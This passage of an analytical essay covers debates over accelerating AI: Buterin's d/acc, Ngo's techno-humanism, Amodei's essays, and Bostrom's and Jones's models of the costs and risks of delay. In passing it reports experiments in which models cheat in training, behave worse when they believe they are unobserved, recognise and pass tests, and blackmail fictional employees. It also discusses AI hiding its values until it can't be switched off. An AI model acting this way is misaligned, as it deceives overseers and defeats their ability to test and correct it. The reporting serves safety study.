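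He called his alternative "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and the rest is borrowed from e/acc. He wanted supporters to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power instead of concentrating it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, he said that geography had left island peoples free to trade and to value freedom, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. He wanted inventors to make the whole world easier to defend.

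His examples covered four kinds of defence:

| Kind of defence | Examples | How they help |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Solar panels, satellite internet | Households can cope when war or disaster cuts off central supplies |
| Biological | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, faster vaccines | An epidemic spreads less, without lockdowns |
| Computer security | Zero-knowledge proofs | A person can prove she is over 18 without giving her name |
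| Information | Community Notes on Twitter | A correction appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful |

None of these would stop a superintelligence. Buterin also doubted that people could control one by giving it orders, and asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Most adults could soon talk the child into signing a paper to free them. He tentatively suggested that people might eventually merge with AI through devices connected to the brain.

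Buterin revised his programme on 5 January 2025 in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He now thought that speeding up good technologies might not be enough, because powerful AI could be only a few years away. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), he proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and preparing a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. He wanted the pause only if liability proved too weak, and thought a year or two of it might give people time to prepare.

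Buterin's soft pause is in tension with his fear of central power, since someone would have to be able to switch off the chips. To address this, he proposed building large AI chips that would run only if three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The same permission would apply to every chip, so nobody could cut off a rival and keep their own machines running. This would protect countries from one another, but any one of the three bodies could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

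### Ngo's techno-humanism

Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, answered Andreessen a month before Buterin did and conceded even more. He thought techno-optimism had been right for almost all of human history, and that people still underrate technology and individual liberty. One of his examples was the malaria vaccine RTS,S, which spent 23 years in clinical trials. Six of those years were due to precautions the World Health Organization demanded after other regulators had approved it.

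He then listed problems that had grown along with technology. Wars had become more destructive, oppressors could exploit their victims on a larger scale, and carelessness or malice in a laboratory might start a pandemic. He counted factory farming as exploitation too. Yet he did not think these problems refuted techno-optimism, because richer countries fight less often and cheap cultured meat could end factory farming. He wrote that he would still have called himself a techno-optimist if there had been nothing else to worry about.

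AI changed Ngo's mind because of an assumption that techno-optimists seldom state. They assume that free people tend to improve the world because they push it towards things they value, and that technology lets them push harder. If AI systems make more and more of the decisions, the world will move towards what those systems value instead. Ngo thought the most likely result was good, with AIs acting as wise teachers, but he also thought they might acquire alien values and hide them until people could no longer switch them off. This is a better argument than a general call for caution because it explains why two centuries of good results might not continue.

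Ngo called his position "techno-humanism", borrowing the term from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It combines techno-optimism with a programme for understanding what people value and how to keep technology serving it. Researchers would study the motives of AI systems and test new ways for people to vote, forecast and settle disagreements. Ngo compared humanity to a teenage driver who needs good brakes more than extra speed. He also warned his own side about the familiar argument that humanity's whole future outweighs any present harm, because people have used such reasoning to justify tyranny.

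Some readers replied that techno-optimism was already humane and did not need a new name. Jason Crawford's Roots of Progress, for example, had long promoted both technology and human welfare. A more serious weakness of techno-humanism is that better voting systems take decades to develop, while Ngo expected AI to overtake people soon. He admitted that techno-humanists still lacked a compelling picture of the future they wanted.

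### A century of medicine in a decade

Dario Amodei described a very good future with AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He complained that people took him for a doomer because his company, Anthropic, spent so much effort on risk. He said he concentrated on the risks because they were "the only thing standing between us" and that future. He also thought that market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, but that people's choices could greatly change the risks, which a fatalist about AI would deny.

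Amodei imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of copies. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026. He then tried to estimate how much it would speed up each field. In biology, he estimated, about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress, and a small number of people make most of these discoveries. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists knew from the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei concluded that enough brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He did not expect a hundredfold gain, because cells take days to grow, trials take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

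His forecasts run from the arrival of such an AI, and he was surer of some than of others:

| Field | Forecast for the following 5–10 years | Amodei's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 50–100 years of ordinary progress, enough to defeat most diseases | His central prediction, though he expects errors of detail |
| Mental health | Cures or prevention for most mental illness | Similar, by the same reasoning |
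| Poverty | New medicines reach poor countries quickly, and those countries grow richer than rich ones are today | Optimistic about the medicines, hopeful about the growth |
| Peace and democracy | AI could help either side | Success "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely" |
| Work and meaning | People still find meaning in relationships and difficult projects | He has no clear answer on how they will earn a living |

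The tenfold figure is the weakest step. In hindsight, somebody could have invented gene editing sooner, but some of those 25 years probably went into developing cheaper DNA sequencing and other tools the inventors needed. Amodei offered his numbers as educated guesses, and even if he is wrong by a factor of three, his forecast is still far more hopeful than most governments' plans.

### Amodei against doomerism

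On 26 January 2026, Amodei published a sequel about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it, he asked readers to suppose that 50 million geniuses appeared in one country around 2027 and worked ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would want to know whether they were hostile, whether terrorists could hire them, and whether a dictator could use them to take over the world. Even if the country were peaceful, it could put much of the world out of work. Amodei thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully.

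In the same essay he made a version of the techno-optimists' charge himself. He called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and used "doomerism" more broadly to mean thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He argued that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, borrowing the language of religion and science fiction and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He thought the resulting backlash led politicians to care mostly about AI's opportunities by 2026, even though the danger was much closer.

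Amodei also disputed the theory behind the most pessimistic forecasts, that training an AI on many tasks will teach it to seek power. He objected that the theory's supporters treat a vague argument with hidden assumptions as proof. He said Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal.

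But these odd personalities worried him too. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model, Claude, not to cheat and then trained it in settings where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, seemed to conclude that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers fixed this by inviting it to cheat, explaining that this would help them find faults in the training. In another experiment, they altered a model's internal workings to make it believe nobody was testing it, and it behaved worse. That result counts against the hope that engineers will learn all they need from weak systems, since a model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe.

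Amodei therefore wanted companies to train models in good character, look inside them for signs of deception, and publish what they find. He supported laws in California and New York that require large developers to disclose their safety practices, and said governments should pass stronger rules if the evidence grows stronger. He believed there was a real chance of catastrophe, but he rejected the view that it was certain and opposed drastic action for the time being.

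### Who decides what counts as defence?

Accelerationists reply that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. Researchers who can design a vaccine quickly also know a good deal about designing a virus, and a program that finds flaws in software helps people exploit them as well as fix them. If officials decide which inventions are defensive, they acquire the central power that Buterin fears. The list of defensive technologies can also grow. A day of talks in November 2024, which ended with the *d/acc closing panel* of Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024), covered brain technology and longer lives alongside computer security. Longer lives are desirable, but they are "defensive" only if the word covers almost anything good.

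Buterin mostly avoids the problem of officials by relying on funders, the approval of other inventors, and liability. A court can wait until a product does harm, so nobody has to classify it in advance. Liability works for ordinary accidents but not for extinction, because no one would be left to sue. Approval is also a weak incentive when a dangerous product makes more money. The physicist Michael Nielsen admired how the essay combined ideas that people usually think conflict, but in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) he thought Buterin had left open how markets would have to change to steer technology.

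Accelerationists also object that the exception for AI is a large one. Today AI is one technology among many, but if it comes to do most research and work, it will produce nearly all economic growth, and pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Amodei's own forecasts strengthen this objection, because he expects AI to produce most of the century's medicine. But some people who favour slowing AI think growth would still exceed 5% a year if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, because companies would keep putting existing systems into robots and other machines. That depends partly on the kind of pause, since limits on chips would also slow the training of robots.

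The AI researcher Matthew Barnett raised a related complaint about double standards on the day Amodei's sequel appeared. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defended faster AI because it would bring better medicine and greater wealth to the billions of people now alive. He noted that critics ask him about the next billions of years almost only when the subject is AI. That complaint is reasonable against anyone whose case rests on the distant future, but it does not answer Buterin, who can point out that an AI catastrophe would also kill the billions now alive.

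### Can defence keep up with superintelligence?

Stricter risk advocates doubt that Buterin's defences would be enough. He argued that each generation of technology tends to fix the problems of the one before, citing smog, acid rain and the ozone layer. Those harms built up slowly enough for people to repair them, but people might not get a second chance with a superintelligence.

Better AI may also favour attackers. A programmer can train a machine to manipulate people by rewarding it whenever someone agrees with it. Training one to protect people from manipulation is much harder, because nobody has a precise test for when persuasion becomes unfair. Buterin has replied that strong defences in one field can make up for weak defences in another. Cannons defeated castles, but he thinks it is unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.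 His critics answered that securing computers does not stop a biological virus from spreading through the air.

Buterin's original plan was a gamble that the gains in capability from extra computing power shrink as machines grow, which nobody has measured for superintelligence. If they do shrink, people who control most of the world's chips could defeat an escaped, stronger AI with weaker ones that they trust. If the gains stay large, the stronger AI may win with far fewer chips, a possibility that his soft pause at least allows for.

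Mowshowitz liked much of Amodei's January essay and thought it suited readers new to the subject. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he objected that Amodei used "doomerism" as a slur, named none of the people he meant, and answered a weak version of their argument. He quoted Yudkowsky's reply that it makes no difference how many goals a machine has, because a superintelligence whose goals are paperclips and staples has as much use for power as one whose only goal is paperclips. Mowshowitz agreed that campaigners had made mistakes, including the pause letter of 2023, but he blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. Neither he nor Amodei offered evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations.

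Mowshowitz also quoted Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay, who said Amodei had reversed the burden of proof. Stewart wanted the people building AI to show that it won't destroy the world.

As head of Anthropic, Amodei gains when people believe AI is immensely powerful. Quartz described his warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was by then doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. He gains less obviously from telling customers that his own model blackmailed fictional employees in a test, so that admission deserves more weight than a sales pitch. His claim that others will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does needs the most checking, because it excuses the company from stopping. Mowshowitz took it as a commitment to racing. It is also the nearest Amodei came to fatalism.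 He called the coming "rite of passage" inevitable in the essay's first paragraph, but eight months later he was calling for the industry to slow down.

### Optimists with something to lose

Amodei hopes that today's children will think of cancer as their parents think of scurvy, so it would be odd to accuse him of expecting too little from technology. Buterin and Ngo also want the benefits soon. A critic can still say that all three have misjudged the danger, or that Amodei's salary affects his judgement, but not that gloom about technology explains their warnings.

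Their policies are easier to attack, and their optimism makes the attack stronger. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype can easily support a two-year pause, because she expects to lose only some better chatbots. If Amodei is right about medicine, the same pause could delay cures for most diseases by two years, and deaths from those diseases in the meantime would count against it. A delay is therefore hardest to justify for those who expect the most from AI, and they need an estimate of how much risk it would remove.

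## Calculating what delay costs, 2003 to 2026

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths and the reply that some delays are worth it both need numbers to support them. Philosophers and economists have been trying to supply these since 2003. They all weigh the time that waiting gives researchers to make AI safer against the deaths that occur in the meantime. Their answers range from launching at once to waiting ten million years because they disagree about whose lives count, how much AI could extend people's lives, and how fast waiting reduces the danger.

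### Ten trillion lives a second

In "Astronomical Waste", published in 2003, Nick Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by not yet having settled the stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to hold about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that each could support 10¹⁰ people. That makes 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, the loss is:

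10²³ / (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives per second of delay

Bostrom rounded this down to ten trillion. He put the figure at about 10²⁹ if future people could live as computer simulations. For comparison, about two people die every second on Earth today.

This looks like the best argument for haste that anyone has made, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Stars burn for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. Suppose the usable period is a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then gains 1% of everything, which is as much as a delay of this length would lose:

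0.01 × 1 billion years = 10 million years

Bostrom wrote that because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He was speaking for total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, and his result depends on their view that a happy life that never begins is a loss.

A person-affecting view counts only people who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, so it does not treat the empty galaxies as a loss. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom thought this a large disaster, but one on roughly the same scale as poverty and disease. However, if some people now alive could survive until medicine stops ageing, they stand to gain enormously, and they would lose that gain if AI killed them or if they died of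 old age first. Someone with this view therefore has to balance speed against safety, and in 2003 Bostrom did not try to say where the balance lies.

### Arguments over the far future

"Astronomical Waste" is one of the founding texts of what is now called longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should be a moral priority. Applied to AI, this view supports going slower if that reduces the risk at all, an argument against acceleration that depends on hardly any facts.

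Even people who want to go slower have found this kind of calculation alarming. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who agrees with him that AI could cause extinction, answered in a 2016 book that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took such reasoning literally. A leader who did could justify killing a million people for a tiny reduction in risk that nobody could check.

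Other critics deny that ordinary people share the values behind the calculation. One of them, commenting on Bostrom's 2026 paper on the forum LessWrong, pointed to falling birth rates, to how little people save, and to a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people who were simply asked did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Barnett makes a related complaint, that critics apply such reasoning almost only to AI. A defender replied that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that most of their short-sightedness comes from being unable to predict the future. Extinction is an exception because its result, a country with nobody left alive, is easy to predict.

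The calculation is also harder to apply to the danger from AI. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the loss of all intelligent life that began on Earth, but a superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies itself. Whether the stars would then go to waste depends on whether the machine has experiences worth having. Some people would welcome AI as humanity's successor because it might. Longtermists who oppose acceleration usually expect the machine's future to be worth very little, but nobody knows how to test that.

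### How long to run a dangerous machine

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, left the galaxies out of his calculation. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) he imagines an AI that raises everyone's income at rate g for as long as it runs, but has a chance d each year of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years before it switches the AI off for good. After that, incomes stay level and the danger is over.

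Let v be the value of a year of life today, in multiples of what a person consumes in a year. American estimates put the value of a life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what an average person consumes, so v is about 6. In the simplest version, which uses logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. A year of life after T years of growth is then worth v + gT, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−dT). Society wants the largest value of:

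e^(−dT) × (v + gT)

Running the AI a little longer adds g to the value of each year, but puts a fraction d of the whole value at risk. The time to stop is when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

g = d × (v + gT), which gives T = 1/d − v/g

With growth of 10% a year, a yearly risk d of 1% and v = 6, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich, and there has been a one-in-three chance that everyone died. If d is 2%, T is 50 − 60, which is negative, so society should never switch the AI on. The whole range of opinion about AI lies between those two cases, and nobody can measure d well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

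The 40-year figure also assumes that rich people go on enjoying extra money. Many economists think its value fades faster. They might put the value of a year of life at 7 − 1/c, where c is income relative to today's. This value starts at 6, as before, but stays below 7 however high income rises. The same balancing of gain against loss now gives c = 11/7, so society should stop when people are 57% richer, which takes four and a half years. Changing the assumption about how people value money, with the same technology, therefore cuts the acceptable risk from a third to about 4%.

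The acceptable risk of extinction rises again if AI lengthens lives. Suppose AI offers a single gamble. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year from 6 to at most 7, which justifies a risk of up to one in seven, about 14%. Doubling everyone's remaining years, with no extra money, justifies a risk of up to 50% if people care about the later years as much as the earlier ones. Extinction takes away years of life, so a technology that adds years can offset the risk in a way that money can't. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes the same two features of Jones's work: the best running time is highly sensitive to how fast extra money loses its value, and lower mortality greatly raises the total risk worth taking.

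Techno-optimists who promise cures therefore have a much better argument than those who promise growth. Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade would count for more in Jones's model than the material abundance Andreessen promises.

### The price of a percentage point

In Jones's model, society can stop the AI but can't pay to make it safer. He added the option of spending on safety in a later paper, "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?" (2025).

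If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual US output per person. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or around 6% of income. Jones compares this with the pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

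All this assumes that the spending reduces the risk. Paying $100,000 is worthwhile if it removes a 1% risk, but not if it removes only a hundredth of that risk. Jones allowed for uncertainty about both the size of the danger and the effectiveness of the spending, and most of his calculations still supported spending at least 1% of output a year, without counting future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, far more than anyone spends on making AI safe. A techno-optimist who rejects longtermism and wants AI soon could accept this result without supporting any delay.

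### Surgery or Russian roulette

By 2026 Bostrom had returned to the question he left open in 2003, and his answer startled many people who had learned to worry about AI from him. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play roulette goes home healthy, whereas everyone alive today is going to die anyway. He compares it instead to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill her immediately, but without it she has a small chance of dying every day, and those chances add up. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

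He starts with a bare choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he supposes, people have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years or so. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

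(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

Readers remember this figure, but it comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400-year lifespan. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a limit of only 33% for an AI that adds 20 years to people's lives. If superintelligence let people live a million years, the limit would be 99.996%. A long enough life will justify practically any risk, so the result depends more on the assumed lifespan than on anything about AI.

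The limit also depends on the discount rate. Many economists discount the future, and at an annual rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for a twentieth of a year now. With that rate in Bostrom's formulas, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of 33 and the 40 years to 18, which lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 72%.

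Bostrom then allows for risk aversion, meaning that ten more years are worth more to someone who has 30 left than to someone who has 1,390. That lowers the limit to about 61%. His setting for risk aversion comes from studies in health economics, but it assumes a fairly high tolerance for risk. Leaving discounting aside, it implies that a person with 40 years to live would accept a coin toss between dying tonight and living another 102 years, a gamble many people would refuse.

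### When to launch

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so most of the paper is about timing. Let p be the risk from launching today, and suppose safety research cuts that risk at a steady rate r. Ordinary causes kill people at a rate of m₀ a year before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, and at m₁ afterwards, which he sets at 1/1,400. The best waiting time is then:

t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

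If this is zero or less, launching at once is best. Under the formula, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), and then launch. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%, and someone who starts at a 50% risk waits a little over nine years.

Adding the complications one after another moves the answer around a good deal:

| Starting risk, and how fast it falls | Length of life only | With a 3% discount rate | And life twice as good afterwards | And risk aversion |
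|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% a year | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

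Long waits pay only when the danger is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research works quickly, the job is soon done, and if it hardly works at all, there is little to wait for. (One published entry doesn't fit the formula. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it should be 31 years, not 14.)

Better lives after the launch make a shorter wait optimal, but only up to a point, because someone who expects a very good future mainly wants to be sure of reaching it. At a 3% discount rate, with research removing a tenth of the risk each year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at once if the risk were above about 34%.

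The model's annual death rate, m₀, deserves more scrutiny than it has had. Bostrom sets it at 2.5%, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the world's population. He chose 2.5% so that people would have 40 years left on average, but most people die towards the end of those years, not at a steady rate throughout. A short delay therefore leads to about a third as many deaths as the model assumes. With today's actual death rate, the risk at which people should stop waiting falls from 19% to about 6%, and someone who starts at a risk of 20% should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months. The correction shrinks for longer waits, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

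### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The steady rate of safety research is unrealistic as well, and Bostrom replaces it. Until someone has built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the thing itself, and perhaps get its help. He expects a burst of rapid progress, then less and less as they use up the easy ideas. The rates below come from one of his scenarios, and the last column applies his simplest formula to each:

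| Stage after the system exists | How long it lasts | Risk removed per year | Waiting pays while the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | Weeks to months | 70% | 2% |
| Fast progress | About a year | 25% | 8% |
| Slower progress | Several years | 5% | 32% |
| Very slow progress | Indefinitely | 2% | 54% |

Almost any level of risk therefore justifies a pause in the first months, but hardly any does after a few years. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists, then stopping for months or a few years before putting it to full use. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the early stage to reach the productive months sooner.

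This advice depends on the burst of progress. Many risk advocates expect the opposite, because a system that could overpower its makers is the most dangerous thing they could study, and one that can already deceive them may spoil the research. If most of the useful work has to be done before the system exists, the same arithmetic favours slower development up to that point.

Bostrom also considers a case in which researchers test the system and launch only if the results are good. Suppose the system is equally likely to carry an 80% risk or a 5% risk, and that riskier systems fail tests more often. Passing one test then lowers the chance that it is the dangerous kind from 50% to 17%, and passing a second lowers it to 4%. But if a dangerous system recognises tests and always passes them, a possibility that Anthropic's experiment raised, a pass leaves the chance at about 50%. Bostrom cautions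 that tests are useful only if those in charge are willing to let a bad result delay the launch.

### People outside the sum

These results depend even more on the person-affecting view than on the 1,400 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Damon Binder published in 2021, instead takes the survival of humanity as the aim, and the risk of waiting is that something other than AI destroys humanity in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the AI risk is below 1%. Bostrom's formula gives eight months for the same starting risk and rate of decline, because he replaces humanity's yearly chance of extinction with the yearly death rate of individual people, which is 25 times as high in his model.

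Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noticed that selfish people should rationally accept more risk than that, so sharing safety techniques with them might lead them to launch AI sooner and not make the world safer.

Bostrom's critics on LessWrong immediately attacked this assumption. One called the person-affecting stance "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions, and said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. Another pointed out that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves out both wishes.

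Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the stance all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible moral view, and that philosophers learn something by working out each part separately. He also argued that governments act much more as if they cared about present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. He said that people have a reason to wait if they love their grandchildren and a reason to hurry if they love their parents, so the two may roughly cancel.

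His defence of the method is fair, but his comparison with governments is irrelevant, because a government can neglect the unborn and still think it would be terrible if there were no future people. Even a mild concern of that kind is enough to change the result. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, suppose people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. By Bostrom's formula, they should then wait almost 20 years instead of nine, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. A person would not have to be a longtermist to choose the longer wait, even though in the model the extra decade leads to the deaths of more than a sixth of the people now alive.

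Another reader found a problem that remains even if only living people count. A footnote in the paper allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. An AI with a 97% chance of killing everyone is then as good as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Hardly anyone would agree to the second. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable and had only said that life expectancy rises up to that point. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that life expectancy can't settle what anyone may do.

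### Asking the patient

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, so who would have to consent to a launch? In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says Bostrom's paper shocked him. He objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests a shockingly elitist mindset. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he might find excessive, so he proposes requiring a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts they would agree. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would rudely ask what you had been smoking.

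He may be right about the answer, though he cites no survey. A majority could also be wrong about its own interests, and its decision would be as binding on the dying if it chose delay as on the young if it chose speed. But nothing in Bostrom's calculations entitles a company to decide for everyone else. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis can inform the decision whoever ought to make it. He added that the outcome will probably come from processes that are far from ideal, so what matters is how people might nudge them.

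Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a bold claim that he can defend by retreating to a modest one. If anyone objects to the recklessness, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström admits that this exchange is imaginary, but several commenters expected people to quote the surgery comparison and forget the conditions. Bostrom called that plausible and said he had no talent for staying on message. In February 2026, Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The abstract names the person-affecting stance, but a reader who doesn't know the term is unlikely to guess that it leaves out every future generation. The paper also leaves out what Bostrom calls arcane matters, such as simulated worlds, aliens and the welfare of digital minds. He planned a companion analysis of how to minimise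 existential risk, but warned that he might never write it.

### Old patients, young patients and other cures

The surgery comparison assumes that there is no other treatment. Readers suggested several: medicine against ageing, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and specialised AI for biology that never becomes a superintelligence. If ordinary research gave people 200 years, then in the case where AI risk falls by a tenth each year, they should wait until it is below 4%, not 19%. Bostrom agrees that such alternatives would favour a longer wait. In his example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They could then delay superintelligence for 50 years and lose fewer lives than in ten years at today's death rate. He thinks such progress has been slow so far and that cryonics faces formidable social obstacles. But he tests these breakthroughs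 only as a variation on the model, without estimating how likely they are. One reader complained that the most reasonable alternative to superintelligence deserved its own probability.

Mowshowitz's old proposal, that people worried about AI should campaign harder for growth in other fields, would be most useful here. If medicine advances faster without superintelligence, delaying superintelligence does less harm. A risk advocate can therefore consistently want both slower AI and quicker drug approval.

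A person's age affects the best launch date as much as medicine does. If the risk from launching is 40% today and falls by a tenth each year, then by Bostrom's formula someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 11 years, while someone with ten years left should want to launch today. He accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed and the least to lose. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, the best date is earlier.

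He considers the objection that someone who has reached 70 has had a full life, so society should give priority to the young, which would lengthen the wait significantly. He rejects it, citing a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

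The calculations also assume that everyone gets the treatment and that the worst outcome is death. If only a fifth of people received the 1,400 years, the average would fall to about 310, but the bare limit would fall only from 97% to 87% because the potential gain is so large. The possibility of outcomes worse than death is a more serious problem. Some readers feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom points out that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, and takes this as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of misalignment, but that follows only if the survivors are glad to be alive.

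### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom does not think his results support any particular policy, because nobody can simply pick the best date and make it happen. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. People who pause too early may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful countries, or into military projects if the rules exempt national security. Chips may go on improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A government may build a system of control to enforce the pause and then keep that system. The pause may also become permanent, which Bostrom suggests could happen if the people in charge are always healthy and have decades left, because they will always have a personal reason to wait a little longer.

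He gives no probabilities for these, and some make others less likely. For example, a pause that lets research continue abroad is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban. But they show why the waiting times in his tables are not recommendations. If a two-year pause has a fair chance of becoming a fifty-year one, a person-affecting calculation has to include the longer delay.

The pause he finds most attractive is one in which the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. It needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says the leading companies are only months apart, so this pause would be short. Governments could enforce a longer one, though they would be more likely to militarise AI or never lift the ban. He thinks this danger is smaller if officials impose a pause for practical reasons than if it comes from a mass political movement that has made the idea of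 superintelligence shameful.

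## The charge enters American politics, 2024 to June 2026

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill set off the first big American fight over a law to prevent AI catastrophe. It would not have paused AI development, but opponents blamed it on "doomers", and by 2025 the White House's adviser on AI was using the word too.

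### California's SB 1047

The bill was narrow. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed duties on developers only if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations at a cost of over $100 million, or spent more than $10 million adapting such a model. Wiener said in July that no model then on the market was that large. Before training, developers had to protect the model from theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. They could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". An independent auditor would check their compliance every year from 2026, and the state's Attorney General could sue.

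Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting, with little supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition, which did not mention extinction, also covered other harms of similar severity.

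Many opponents objected to what the bill did, for reasons that did not depend on anyone's attitude to doom. Andrew Ng told KQED that it regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, warned that it would cripple academic research, which relies on openly released models. Developers of those models feared being held responsible for whatever strangers did with them.

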